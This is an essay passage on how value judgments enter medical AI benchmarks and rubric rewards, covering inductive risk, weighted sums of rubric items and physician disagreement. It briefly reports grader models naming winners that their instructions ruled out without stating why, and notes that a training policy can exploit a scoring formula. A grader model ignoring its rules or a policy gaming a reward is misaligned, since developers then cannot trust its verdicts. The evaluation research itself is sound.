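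A claim can therefore be testable and still depend on values. Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), calls such claims *mixed*. She defines a mixed claim as an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which defining at least one variable requires a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. "Long commutes lower well-being" is mixed because researchers can test it only after deciding what well-being is. "This training method improves health advice" is also mixed, because an experiment can show it to be false only given some view of what good advice is. In a rubric-based experiment, the rubric supplies that view.

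Alexandrova accepts mixed claims in science, because avoiding them would mean giving up the study of well-being. She recommends that scientists make the value judgments explicit, check whether they are controversial, and consult the people affected. HealthBench's consensus criteria partly follow this advice, because several physicians had to agree that a criterion applied. But the people affected by medical advice are mostly patients, who may not want what physicians agree on.

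### How three models classified HealthBench's criteria

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to count how many of the consensus criteria are openly evaluative, to find out whether normative wording makes physicians disagree more. It does, but only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro labelled each criterion as factual, procedural or normative, and the researchers took the majority label. They counted 74 criteria in the 30 distinct texts. The majority label was normative for 52 of them (70.3%).

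The three models agreed only moderately. Two models gave a criterion the same label 80% of the time on average, but because all of them used "normative" so often, they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, is therefore

(0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.43

Gemini classified 70.6% of the criteria as normative, GPT 76.3% and Claude 91.2%. None of these percentages gives a whole number out of 74, so the researchers probably calculated them on a different basis from the majority figure.

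Every model's share was above two-thirds, so most of the consensus criteria probably express a view of what a reply should be like. This fits poorly with *RubricsTree*, in which Zhang and colleagues recommend the criteria as a training signal because they are "deterministic, unambiguous" and agreed on by raters. But physicians can agree that a criterion applies to a conversation and still disagree about whether a reply meets it. On emergency referrals, they split on whether the reply met the criterion in 25.8% of cases.

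The exact percentage means little because Borgohain and Mariathas don't define the three labels, and a gap of 21 points between models suggests that each applied them differently. "Recommends emergency care when symptoms suggest a stroke" could count as procedural because it describes a step, or as normative because it implies what someone should do. It could even count as factual, because the grader only has to check whether the response includes the recommendation.

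The figure also doesn't describe HealthBench as a whole, because consensus criteria are general by design and make up about 14% of its rubric lines, on the larger of the published counts. Criteria for a single prompt can be much more factual. For example, a grader could use a resuscitation guideline to check the point about vasopressin and epinephrine in the cardiac-arrest conversation from *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*.

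Farrow and colleagues found the opposite balance in another set of rubrics, where 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts. A language model had written these rubrics with a method called RubricHub, using background information about the correct answers. The researchers used them to compare correct medical answers with answers containing false claims. When they removed the factual criteria, the share of hard pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%, so factual criteria are clearly valuable for catching factual errors. The experiment can't show how useful normative criteria are, though, because the bad answers were false rather than unclear or alarmist.

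All these labels describe the wording of a criterion. The ambulance rule would probably count as factual, although its writer had to make a value judgment to arrive at it. The 70.3% therefore covers only criteria whose wording shows a value judgment, and others may also depend on one.

### The cost of each error

Even a factual question can require a value judgment if someone has to answer it under uncertainty. Richard Rudner argued this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we need to be much more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the chance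 of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

For emergency referrals, the argument takes a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that the patient has an emergency, M the cost of missing an emergency and F the cost of an unnecessary referral. Not referring the patient has an expected cost of pM, and referring the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Referral is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

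If a missed emergency and a needless referral are equally bad, the threshold for recommending emergency care is a 50% chance of an emergency. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 1%. Two physicians can therefore agree that a patient has a 5% chance of a heart attack but disagree about whether to recommend emergency care, because one thinks a missed emergency is ten times as bad and the other thinks it is a hundred times as bad. If the second physician writes the rubric, the item will read "recommends emergency care" and won't include the ratio behind it.

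Results in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) show the same trade-off for a related decision, whether to recommend care now or ask the patient for more information. The researchers tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option a developer gives it, at 135 points in patient cases. According to the benchmark, 37 of these required a question first. The results depended heavily on how the researchers presented the decision to the model and where they set the cut-off.

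| How the model decided whether to ask | Needed questions it missed (of 37) | Unnecessary questions (of 98) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picked one option from asking and three levels of care | 34 | 1 |
| Judged separately whether it had enough information, with a cut-off chosen on other cases to limit unnecessary questions | 11 | 15 |
| Judged separately whether it had enough information, with a cut-off of 50% | 1 | 54 |

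The middle row has the fewest errors overall, but a simple total treats missing a question the model should have asked and asking an unnecessary one as equally bad. Moving from the middle row to the bottom one avoids ten missed questions but adds 39 unnecessary ones, which is worthwhile if a missed question is more than 3.9 times as bad as an unnecessary one. Moving from the middle row to the top one avoids 14 unnecessary questions but adds 23 missed ones, which makes sense only if a missed question is less than about 0.6 times as bad. We can't tell from the data which ratio is right.

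You and colleagues also used 453 of HealthBench's emergency conversations, those that a majority of physicians had placed in a single category. Of these, 139 were emergencies, 134 were non-emergencies, and 180 were conditional, meaning that the need for emergency care depended on further circumstances. The five models in the study mistook a non-emergency for an emergency in at most six of the 134 cases. However, they only had to choose a category, and a model trained to collect points for clear referrals might behave differently when writing a reply.

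For the conditional category, the researchers' original definition required a reply to seek the missing risk factors before deciding. HealthBench's definition also allows a reply that explains which circumstances would make the situation an emergency. Asking first delays the advice, but listing the circumstances leaves a worried patient to judge whether they apply.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Jev works roughly this way, since the developer can choose the cut-off. HealthBench's grader can't work this way because it has to return true or false.

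In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that scientists face risky choices well before they reach a conclusion. For example, in studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides counted different numbers of tumours because they had to decide how to classify borderline tissue. Those counts then went into the estimate of dioxin's risk.

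A grader looking at a half-clear referral is in much the same position as the pathologists. Under the instructions in *NPCBench*, the grader marks many doubtful items "false". It withholds credit if a desirable item is only partly satisfied, and it doesn't apply the penalty for an error unless it can identify specific offending content. Doubt about whether the referral is clear therefore lowers the score, while doubt about whether other advice is dangerous doesn't. A physician who feared dangerous advice more than unclear writing might want the opposite defaults.

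### Expert opinion or clinical guidelines

Some critics of HealthBench accept that its rubric items contain judgments but object to whose judgments they are. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on expert opinion instead of high-grade clinical evidence risks building regional biases and individual doctors' habits into the rubrics. They consider this problem especially serious in poorer countries, where neglected tropical diseases get little coverage and the advice the rubrics expect may not match local guidelines.

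One proposal is to derive rewards from clinical practice guidelines. Each item would be linked to a particular version of a guideline, and scores would reflect the strength of the evidence under GRADE, a widely used rating system. Further rules would allow exceptions in particular contexts.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, also call hand-written rubrics subjective, and they built an automated alternative that starts from a US guideline on non-small-cell lung cancer. A language-model agent searches the guideline and related evidence, writes an answer to each question, and extracts rubric items, with citations, from that answer. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 items.

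Citing a guideline for each item lets anyone look up the item's source and revise the item when the guideline changes, whereas a physician's reasons for including an item may never have been written down. But guidelines also contain value judgments, so deriving items from them would not remove those judgments from the rubric.

The methods section of a French guideline, *Management of severe asthma exacerbation*, suggests that expert recommendations involve value judgments as well as facts. An organizing committee and its coordinators first chose the questions. The experts then rated the evidence on each outcome, taking cost into account. A high rating led to the wording "should be done" and a lower one to "should probably be done". Where studies were missing or insufficient, the experts could still make a recommendation as expert opinion. Writing the guideline, like writing a rubric, involved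 choosing what to cover, deciding how to word it and setting a threshold. A question the committee didn't choose leaves the same kind of gap as a missing rubric item. A trial can show that a drug shortens hospital stays, but to say that doctors should give it, the panel has to judge that shorter stays are worth the side effects and the expense.

The American Heart Association rates the evidence and the strength of a recommendation on separate scales, and the lowest grades of evidence include expert opinion. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-4o-mini got 94% right when tested on these recommendations. Of the model's 158 errors, 101 concerned recommendations that rested on limited data or expert opinion, and only three concerned those with the strongest evidence. These are counts rather than error rates, so the difference may only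 reflect a larger number of recommendations based on weaker evidence. Either way, a rubric built from these guidelines would include expert opinion, though it would be labeled as such.

*GAPS* also ranks the items it derives from guidelines, sorting desirable content into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, and errors by the severity of the harm. The worst errors fail the whole answer. Evidence can show how often an omission hurts patients, but not how much harm makes the omitted point a must-have. The seven hardest questions, where the evidence only partly supports a decision, average 4.1 must-have items, the same as the purely factual questions. The system therefore doesn't seem to mark fewer items as must-have when the evidence is weaker, though seven questions is a small sample.

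Guidelines can also leave out a question that research has addressed. *Do countries rely on the World Health Organization for translating research findings* examined national guidelines on nutritional care for people with HIV who had not yet started antiretroviral treatment, in sub-Saharan African countries where English is an official language. Despite substantial evidence for giving these patients multiple micronutrients, countries looked to the WHO for a recommendation, and without one they left the decision to clinicians. A rubric that followed these guidelines would have no item on the question, even though African health care is a central concern of Mutisya and colleagues.

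The main argument for guidelines is therefore the procedure behind them. A panel records its questions and grades its evidence, while a physician writing rubric items may do neither. But the physician can write items for the particular conversation. A clinical guideline may well establish that chest pain spreading to the arm needs emergency care, but it is much less likely to cover where in a chatbot's reply the referral should appear.

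### A rubric that declares its values

Developers can also state a rubric's values openly, in the spirit of Alexandrova's recommendation. Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026), in *WHBench*, tested 22 models on 47 questions about women's health, using the same 23 criteria for every question. Two of the criteria concern equity. One requires the answer to consider social determinants of health, such as income and access to care, and the other requires it to avoid bias. The rubric also sets a penalty for failing each criterion, with the heaviest penalties for safety failures. One question concerns breast screening, on which the US Preventive Services Task Force and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists have differed over the years. They had much of the same evidence, so their differences probably reflect, at least in part, how each weighed early detection against false alarms.

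Maurya and colleagues publish the points, so anyone can work out how much each rubric item counts. Avoiding unsafe advice earns 6 points, and giving it loses 5. Considering social determinants earns 3, and failing to consider them loses 2. The researchers add 58 to the total and divide by 150, so that scores run from 0 to 100%. An item's effect on the score therefore depends on the difference between passing and failing, which is 11 points for unsafe advice and 5 for social determinants. Giving unsafe advice lowers the score 2.2 times as much as ignoring a patient's circumstances. Someone who thinks the ratio should be 20 can see which point values to dispute.

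They can also check whether the points do what the researchers intended. The penalties are meant to stop a well-formatted but dangerous answer from scoring well. But an answer that failed only the item on unsafe advice would still score 139/150, or 93%, and *WHBench* counts any score of 80% or higher as correct. In practice, a dangerous answer would usually fail other items as well.

A declared value can still be hard to grade. Two grader models agreed on the equity category 91.7% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.153, the lowest of the categories reported. By these figures, the models would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance, because most verdicts on each item were the same. Maurya and colleagues suggest more concrete criteria and worked examples. Both would probably help, but they would also move some of the judgment from the graders to the people who write the examples,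 as happened with the ambulance rule.

The models' pass rates ranged from 78.0% to 92.9% for avoiding bias, but from 0.7% to 19.1% for social determinants. Maurya and colleagues call equity a universal blind spot. The test conditions may explain part of the result. The instructions called for doses, guidelines, levels of certainty and urgent warning signs, and limited the models to the information provided, but didn't mention social circumstances. The grader had to fail every item that an answer didn't clearly and explicitly meet.

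The item also appears to count on every question, since the total is always 150 points. Only four of the 47 questions specifically target equity. One of the others asks whether heat from a laptop affects female fertility, and a model that answers it correctly without mentioning income or access to care loses five points. Whether the answer or the rubric is at fault depends on what a good answer to such a question should include.

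## Can a weighted sum of items stand for an overall judgment?

In *WHBench*, an answer loses five points for ignoring social circumstances, whatever else it contains. In any weighted sum, an item adds its points regardless of which other items the answer meets. A physician may not judge a whole answer this way, because the value of one piece of advice can depend on the rest. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several good and bad features, have studied when a sum can represent such judgments.

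### When preferences fit a sum

Decision analysts call the features of an option its attributes. An *additive value function* scores each attribute from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The rubric reward has the same form, with the grader's verdicts as the scores.

*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the condition under which a person's preferences over three or more attributes fit an additive value function. The attributes must be *mutually preferentially independent*, a result the paper credits to Debreu (1960) and Keeney and Raiffa (1976). This means that for every group of attributes, the person's preferences among their levels must not depend on the levels of the other attributes, as long as those are the same in both options. One of the paper's examples is a doctor choosing between job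 offers. If she would give up the same amount of salary for a better city whether or not the post is prestigious, her trade-off between salary and location is independent of prestige.

Medical advice can easily break the condition. Suppose a woman writes that her elderly father has had diarrhoea for three days, has passed almost no urine since yesterday and is now confused. An invented rubric gives 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance, 5 for recommending small sips of fluid and 3 for recommending rest. Rest and fluids are useful while the family waits for the ambulance. Without the referral, the same advice suggests that he can recover at home, and he may lose hours he can't afford. A physician might rank four replies like this:

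| Reply | Rubric points | Physician's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambulance, rest and fluids | 18 | 1 |
| Ambulance only | 10 | 2 |
| A refusal to give medical advice | 0 | 3 |
| Rest and fluids only | 8 | 4 |

No other choice of points gives the physician's order. If the ambulance earns a points and rest and fluids together earn h, the first reply scores a + h and the second scores a, so h must be positive to rank the first higher. But h must be negative to rank the refusal, which scores zero, above the advice to stay at home, which scores h. Even if the physician thought the last two replies equally bad, h would have to be zero, and the first two replies would then tie. In training, the error matters most when the policy is still poor. If no reply in a GRPO group mentions an ambulance, the one that recommends rest and fluids scores highest, and training reinforces it.

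For items that are only met or not met, independence isn't always enough. It guarantees that suitable weights exist for up to four items, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five in 1959. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, reproduce it for a person who ranks sets of events by how likely they are. Fishburn, in *Cancellation Conditions*, treats such rankings as preferences over attributes with two levels each, so the result carries over to rubric items. Translated into a rubric, the ranking includes these four preferences:

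- an answer that meets items 1 and 3 over one that meets 2, 4 and 5
- an answer that meets items 2 and 4 over one that meets 1 and 5
- an answer that meets items 2 and 5 over one that meets 3 and 4
- an answer that meets items 4 and 5 over one that meets only 2

If weights could reproduce these preferences, each preference would be an inequality between two sums. Adding the four inequalities gives w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ + 2w₄ + 2w₅ on both sides. That total would have to be greater than itself, so no such weights exist. This problem is much less serious than the missing ambulance. A weighted sum can come very close to matching the preferences, since weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 3 make all four comparisons exact ties, and no physician ranks all 32 combinations of five items.

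### The size of the gaps

A score that ranks answers correctly can still train a model badly, because GRPO compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a physician values three answers at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Their average is 0.57, so training discourages the middle answer. If a scoring rule instead returns the natural logarithms of these values (-1.61, -0.69 and 0), the order is the same, but the average is -0.77, so training reinforces the middle answer.

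Smith and Dyer give an example of this change of scale. A person values a life by multiplying together its quality, the square root of its length and a factor for how much the person can consume. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive function ranks lives correctly. But the sum doesn't preserve the differences in value between lives, because better health is worth more to this person in a longer life.

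For the gaps to be right as well, changing one attribute must bring the same improvement whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer call this condition *difference independence*, and they also require a basic consistency between rankings and gaps. Plain language probably violates difference independence in medical advice. It makes almost any sound reply better, so it needn't reverse a ranking, but it improves a reply with vital instructions far more than one that contains little information for the patient. A fixed 3 points for plain language can't reflect this difference.

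Smith and Dyer report that practitioners often assume difference independence without mentioning it, by scoring each attribute separately and never asking about trade-offs with another. In the example, a person asked which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1.0 would naturally answer 0.6. An additive function that ranks lives correctly needs a midpoint of about 0.45, and one built on 0.6 can rank lives wrongly. The method is nonetheless common in large projects. They mention a US Air Force study that used an additive function with 134 attributes to compare 43 proposed systems.

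Some economists doubt that the strength of a preference means anything, since it doesn't correspond to any choice a person could make. Mark Machina wrote that, if asked to compare the strength of two preferences, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant." A physician who gives one item 10 points and another 5 has answered such a question. In Dyer's experience, people are quite willing to compare improvements, which makes assigning points practical but doesn't show that their answers are consistent.

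### Wholes and their parts

Philosophers have discussed a more general version of the ambulance problem. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called a whole an *organic unity* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives everyday examples, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish. He also discusses a view inspired by Kant, that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if they are vicious. Similarly, advice about rest and fluids can make a response better or worse, depending on what the response says about the ambulance.

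An argument can also assume additivity without anyone noticing. James Rachels (1975) compared a man who drowns his cousin with a man who means to do so, finds the cousin already drowning and watches. Neither seems worse than the other. Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in itself, and so can't make active euthanasia worse than passive. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that such arguments work only if a factor contributes the same amount in every case.

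A rubric with fixed weights for every prompt depends on the same assumption. Plain language may hardly affect how useful a reply is to an emergency physician, but it may matter much more to a frightened parent. HealthBench's prompt-specific items avoid part of this problem because their writers can set the points for one conversation, but items within that conversation can still depend on each other.

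Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that reasons in general behave like this. On his view, called *holism*, a feature that favours something in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. That an object looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. Dancy distinguishes features that favour an action from *enablers*, which allow other features to favour it. In the example of the confused father, the ambulance referral is good advice in itself and also enables the advice on rest and fluids to count in the reply's favour.

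Dancy takes holism to undermine moral principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), reply that a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts. Brown's defence of additivity has a similar result. The naive definition makes the value of "X and Y" equal to the value of X plus the value of Y, but this counts whatever X and Y have in common twice. Brown's definition is

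v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(if X, then Y)

The part "if X, then Y" is what Y adds once X is in place. He argues that if wholes can have parts like this, additivity places almost no limit on how we value them, and even the Kantian view is compatible with it.

The same method repairs the rubric for the confused father. The new rubric gives 10 points for the referral, 5 for "if the reply refers him, it also recommends rest and fluids" and 3 for "if the reply doesn't refer him, it doesn't recommend rest and fluids". An item earns its full points when its "if" condition isn't met. The four replies in the table then earn 18, 13, 8 and 5 points, which matches the physician's ranking. The original rubric failed because of its items, since a sum of different items gives the right result.

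To make the repair, the physician has to notice that the items interact. A rubric with 11 items has 55 pairs that might interact, and one with 30 items, as in *ClinConsensus*, has 435. Interactions can also involve three or more items, and 11 items allow 2,048 combinations of verdicts. Most pairs probably don't interact enough to matter, but the physician has to find the ones that do.

Schwarz holds in *Is value additive?* that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, but he starts from what people want for its own sake, such as freedom from pain. Advice about fluids is valuable as a means to the father's recovery, so the father's case is not a counterexample. But Schwarz's view doesn't help the rubric writer. The grader sees only the reply and not what happens to the patient, so rubric items mostly describe means.

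In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) propose writing rubrics as small Python programs that can contain prerequisites, penalties and overrides. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, a program could switch to a separate branch that rewards other antibiotics and penalizes recommending amoxicillin without a warning. Using HealthBench conversations, they tested whether generated programs could choose physicians' replies over replies a model had written to fit the wrong rubric.

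The best program was right 53% of the time, compared with 52% for a language model applying the original criteria, 64% for GPT-5.5 with no rubric, and 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence about conditional scoring, because Dhole and colleagues translated general criteria meant for the whole benchmark and still added the results with equal weights. Those criteria contain few dependencies as specific as an allergy.

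### Crude sums against expert judgment

Robyn Dawes defended sums on the grounds that they predict well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared people's overall predictions with sums of the same information. The sums usually did better, even when nobody had worked out the best weights. In one of his examples, judges used ten facts about each graduate student to predict the student's grades. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with actual grades on average, while an equally weighted sum of the facts reached 0.60.

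The same paper gives a medical example that is closer to a rubric. Hillel Einhorn (1972) had a leading expert on Hodgkin's disease and two colleagues rate several features of patients' biopsies and then the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a weighted sum of the feature ratings did, with weights fitted to the data. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining it. If that holds for medical advice, a physician should write the items and a formula should combine them. Where the total differs from the physician's overall impression, the total may be the better guide.

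Dawes's argument depends on a condition similar to preferential independence. He expected sums to work when an increase in one feature shifts the prediction in the same direction regardless of the other features, as higher test scores do in predicting grades. Rest and fluids do not meet this condition. Dawes could also check sums and expert judgments against actual grades or survival, but a developer who scores replies to invented patients has no outcome to show whether the sum or the physician was right.

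The weights matter less than one might expect, partly because totals computed with different weights tend to correlate strongly. If answers meet each of three unrelated items equally often, totals with weights of 10, 5 and 3 correlate at 0.90 with totals that weight the items equally. If each pair of items instead correlates at 0.5, because good answers tend to be good all round, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.97.

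Optimization can remove this advantage. Dawes's students weren't trying to raise the total that a psychologist would later compute from their records. An applicant who knew the formula could take easier courses, and grades would then predict less. A policy in training can exploit a formula in the same way, and it gets thousands of attempts. Training may also change how the items correlate. If replies have limited room, meeting one item may often mean missing another. If each pair of items then correlates at -0.4, the two sets of totals in the example correlate at only 0.61. Weights that hardly mattered before training may then matter a great deal.

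In Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment, checklists worked better than overall ratings, which gives Dawes some support. But the model learned from a fixed collection of answer pairs and couldn't keep trying new answers against the checklist, so the result shows little about what happens when a model keeps optimizing for the sum.

### Silent value completion

A developer can also give a grader the items without saying how to trade them off. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, study such graders when they choose between two answers. They define *silent value completion* as naming a winner that the rubric doesn't determine, without stating the extra premise that the choice requires. The term describes only the verdict, not what happens inside the model.

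Their test for whether a rubric determines a winner uses the set of *admissible weights*. These are all the weightings that the rubric permits, with no weight negative and all weights adding up to 1. For each criterion k, let xₖ be 1 if only answer A meets it, -1 if only answer B does and 0 if there is no difference. The difference between the two scores is then

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

This difference has a lowest and a highest value over all admissible weights. If both are positive, A wins under every weighting, and if both are negative, B does. If the range includes zero, the rubric alone isn't enough to pick a winner.

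Their example is the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B recommends one option in a few words.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names two travel options | Met | Not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Met | Not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
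| Selects one option | Not met | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Not met | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins 0.70 to 0.30 with the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin with the second. If the rubric allows these two weightings and everything between them, A's score minus B's can be anywhere from -0.40 to 0.40. Graders can then agree on all eight verdicts and still have no basis for choosing between A and B. If the developer added that the first two criteria must together carry at least 0.60 of the weight, graders could choose A, because it would win by at least 0.20. Pan and colleagues call such a declared addition an *explicit completion*.

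TradeoffBench is a test with simple tasks, such as finding the larger of two numbers. Answers are compared on five criteria that a program can check: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main experiment, graders didn't see the answers. They received a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, and an explicit rule for choosing between them. An answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on something, the grader must return "underdetermined". The instructions banned inventing weights and counting how many criteria each answer won.

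Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, the rate at which they picked an unsupported winner ranged from 8.85% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81.12% (GLM-4-9B).

Many of these choices don't reflect a stable preference. When Pan and colleagues swapped the two answers, GLM-4-9B chose the same position both times in 766 of the conflicts, and so picked a different answer each time. It picked the same answer both times in only 176. Across all six models, all 577 stable choices went to the answer that was better on more criteria, as equal weighting would, even though the instructions had ruled out equal weighting.

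Reasoning nearly eliminated unsupported choices in this setting. Three models with reasoning switched on made 2 in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. They also got every control right, so they weren't just avoiding decisions. A capable grader can therefore follow a rule for conflicts if it has one.

Without such a rule, reasoning doesn't supply the trade-off. GPT-6.1-sol, the most capable model in the study, read the full answers for 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. When the rubric left the trade-offs unspecified, it picked one in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of those (29.8% of the 400) it didn't state the premise behind its choice. Its own report of the criteria showed a conflict every time, so it hadn't overlooked them. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing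 rule. A developer could probably reduce the 29.8% just by asking the model to state its premise.

An explicit rule also can't determine how the grader assesses the answers on each item. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of ordinary answers on which four human raters had all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Given that conflict, the rule called for declining to choose, but GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. In all 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own assessments of the items, which didn't conflict.

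### What justifies the weights

These experiments concern choices between two answers. A training rubric with explicit aggregation specifies its weights, so the grader has none to choose. Implicit aggregation is closer to TradeoffBench, because the grader must decide how many optional items make up for an essential one. A trade-off that the rubric doesn't specify can then determine which answers training reinforces.

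Stating a weight lets others dispute it but doesn't justify it. Some judgments also can't be expressed as weights on HealthBench's scale. In the fever example, even the maximum penalty of 10 points for recommending aspirin would leave the flawed answer 3 points ahead of an empty reply. A physician who thinks any reply recommending aspirin should fail needs a veto, which Pan and colleagues note requires a separate rule.

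A weighted sum could be justified if it reproduces people's own overall choices. Pan and colleagues used HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared two models on four broad criteria, including communication style and safety, and chose an overall winner. The table shows how often an equally weighted sum of a person's four ratings gave a different winner from the person's own choice. The last row follows from the study's published totals.

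| How the four ratings divided | Comparisons with an overall winner | Sum disagreed with the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None against the sum's winner | 22,437 | 0.9% |
| Three for, one against | 723 | 3.9% |
| Two for, one against, one tied | 2,002 | 13.1% |

Equal weights predict the overall judgment remarkably well here, as Dawes would have expected, but less well when the criteria are more evenly split between the two answers. People also seem to have given safety more weight than the other criteria. When only the criterion covering trust, ethics and safety favored the answer with the lower sum, the sum failed to match the overall judgment in 14 of 225 cases, compared with 14 of 498 when only one of the other criteria did. But the same person gave all five ratings, and someone who likes an answer overall may rate it higher on every criterion, which would make the sum look more accurate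 than it is. Conflicts are also likely to be far more common when two medical replies are judged on 11 narrow items than when answers are judged on four broad impressions.

A developer could instead infer weights from an expert's choices. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 raters from MultiPref, another set of human comparisons, using up to four earlier choices per rater in which the criteria conflicted. For two raters, no weights fit those choices. For the others, the weights that fit their choices settled only 110 of 4,847 later comparisons beyond those already settled by the rule for pairs without a conflict. Raters had picked a winner in 106 of those 110, and the weights predicted the wrong one in 16 (15%). With eight choices, no weights fit for four raters, and the error rate was about the same.

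Errors were much more common when someone else rated the criteria. Pan and colleagues looked at 2,707 MultiPref comparisons in which no criterion counted against the winner, so the weights made no difference. The result differed from a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when it was based on that rater's own verdicts on the criteria, and 28.8% of the time when it was based on the average verdicts of three other raters.

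## How much do experts disagree about a single item?

Like the MultiPref raters, experts who grade with rubrics disagree about whether answers meet the criteria. They also disagree about other things.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's rash gives 7 points to a reply that "explains when to seek urgent care", and a reply ends with "see a doctor if it gets worse". Two physicians may disagree about the *verdict* because one accepts that sentence and the other wants named symptoms. They may disagree about the *item* because one thinks it has no place in a rubric for a harmless rash. Even if they agree on both, they may disagree about the *weight* because one thinks 7 points is too many.

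Researchers have measured disagreement about verdicts on a large scale and about items on a small one, but there is hardly any evidence on weights. HealthBench's physician labels record only whether a reply met a criterion. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collected 19,356 criteria from legal and finance professionals, who placed each criterion in one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then chose a point value within that level's range. The levels were meant to make the weights more consistent, but the researchers' checks compared experts on criteria and verdicts, not weights.

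### Split verdicts in HealthBench

The largest measurement comes from Borgohain and Mariathas, who analysed HealthBench's 60,896 physician verdicts. These cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply to a conversation with one consensus criterion. The 186 physicians judged the criterion met in 77.0% of their verdicts. They disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, ranging from 19.2% for criteria on hedging to 30.0% for criteria on seeking context.

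The physicians therefore agreed on 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. If two physicians each said "met" 77% of the time without reading the reply, they would agree with probability

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is then

(0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.36

This is a rough calculation from the published totals. It assumes two graders per case, but a few cases had up to five, and one dissenter is enough to split those.

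### Where the variation lies

Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" verdicts as 1 and "not met" as 0, then fitted a statistical model that divides the variance in verdicts among the physician, the criterion and a remainder.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The share of "met" verdicts has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points across criteria, but only about 7 points across physicians. Few physicians are consistently harsh or lenient, so replacing the strictest ones would hardly reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 points.

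They interpret the remainder as noise, meaning that physicians react differently to particular cases and that one physician may grade the same case differently on another day. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model has no term for the reply. If every physician agreed that 77 of 100 replies met a single criterion and 23 didn't, the model would put all of the variance in the remainder, although nobody disagreed.

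Kappa gives a rough estimate of how much of the remainder is real disagreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is approximately the share of the variance that two graders of the same case have in common, which here is about 36%. The criterion accounts for 16 of those 36 points, so about 20 come from differences between replies that physicians agree on. That leaves about 61 of the remainder's 82 points for disagreement and inconsistency, still by far the largest part.

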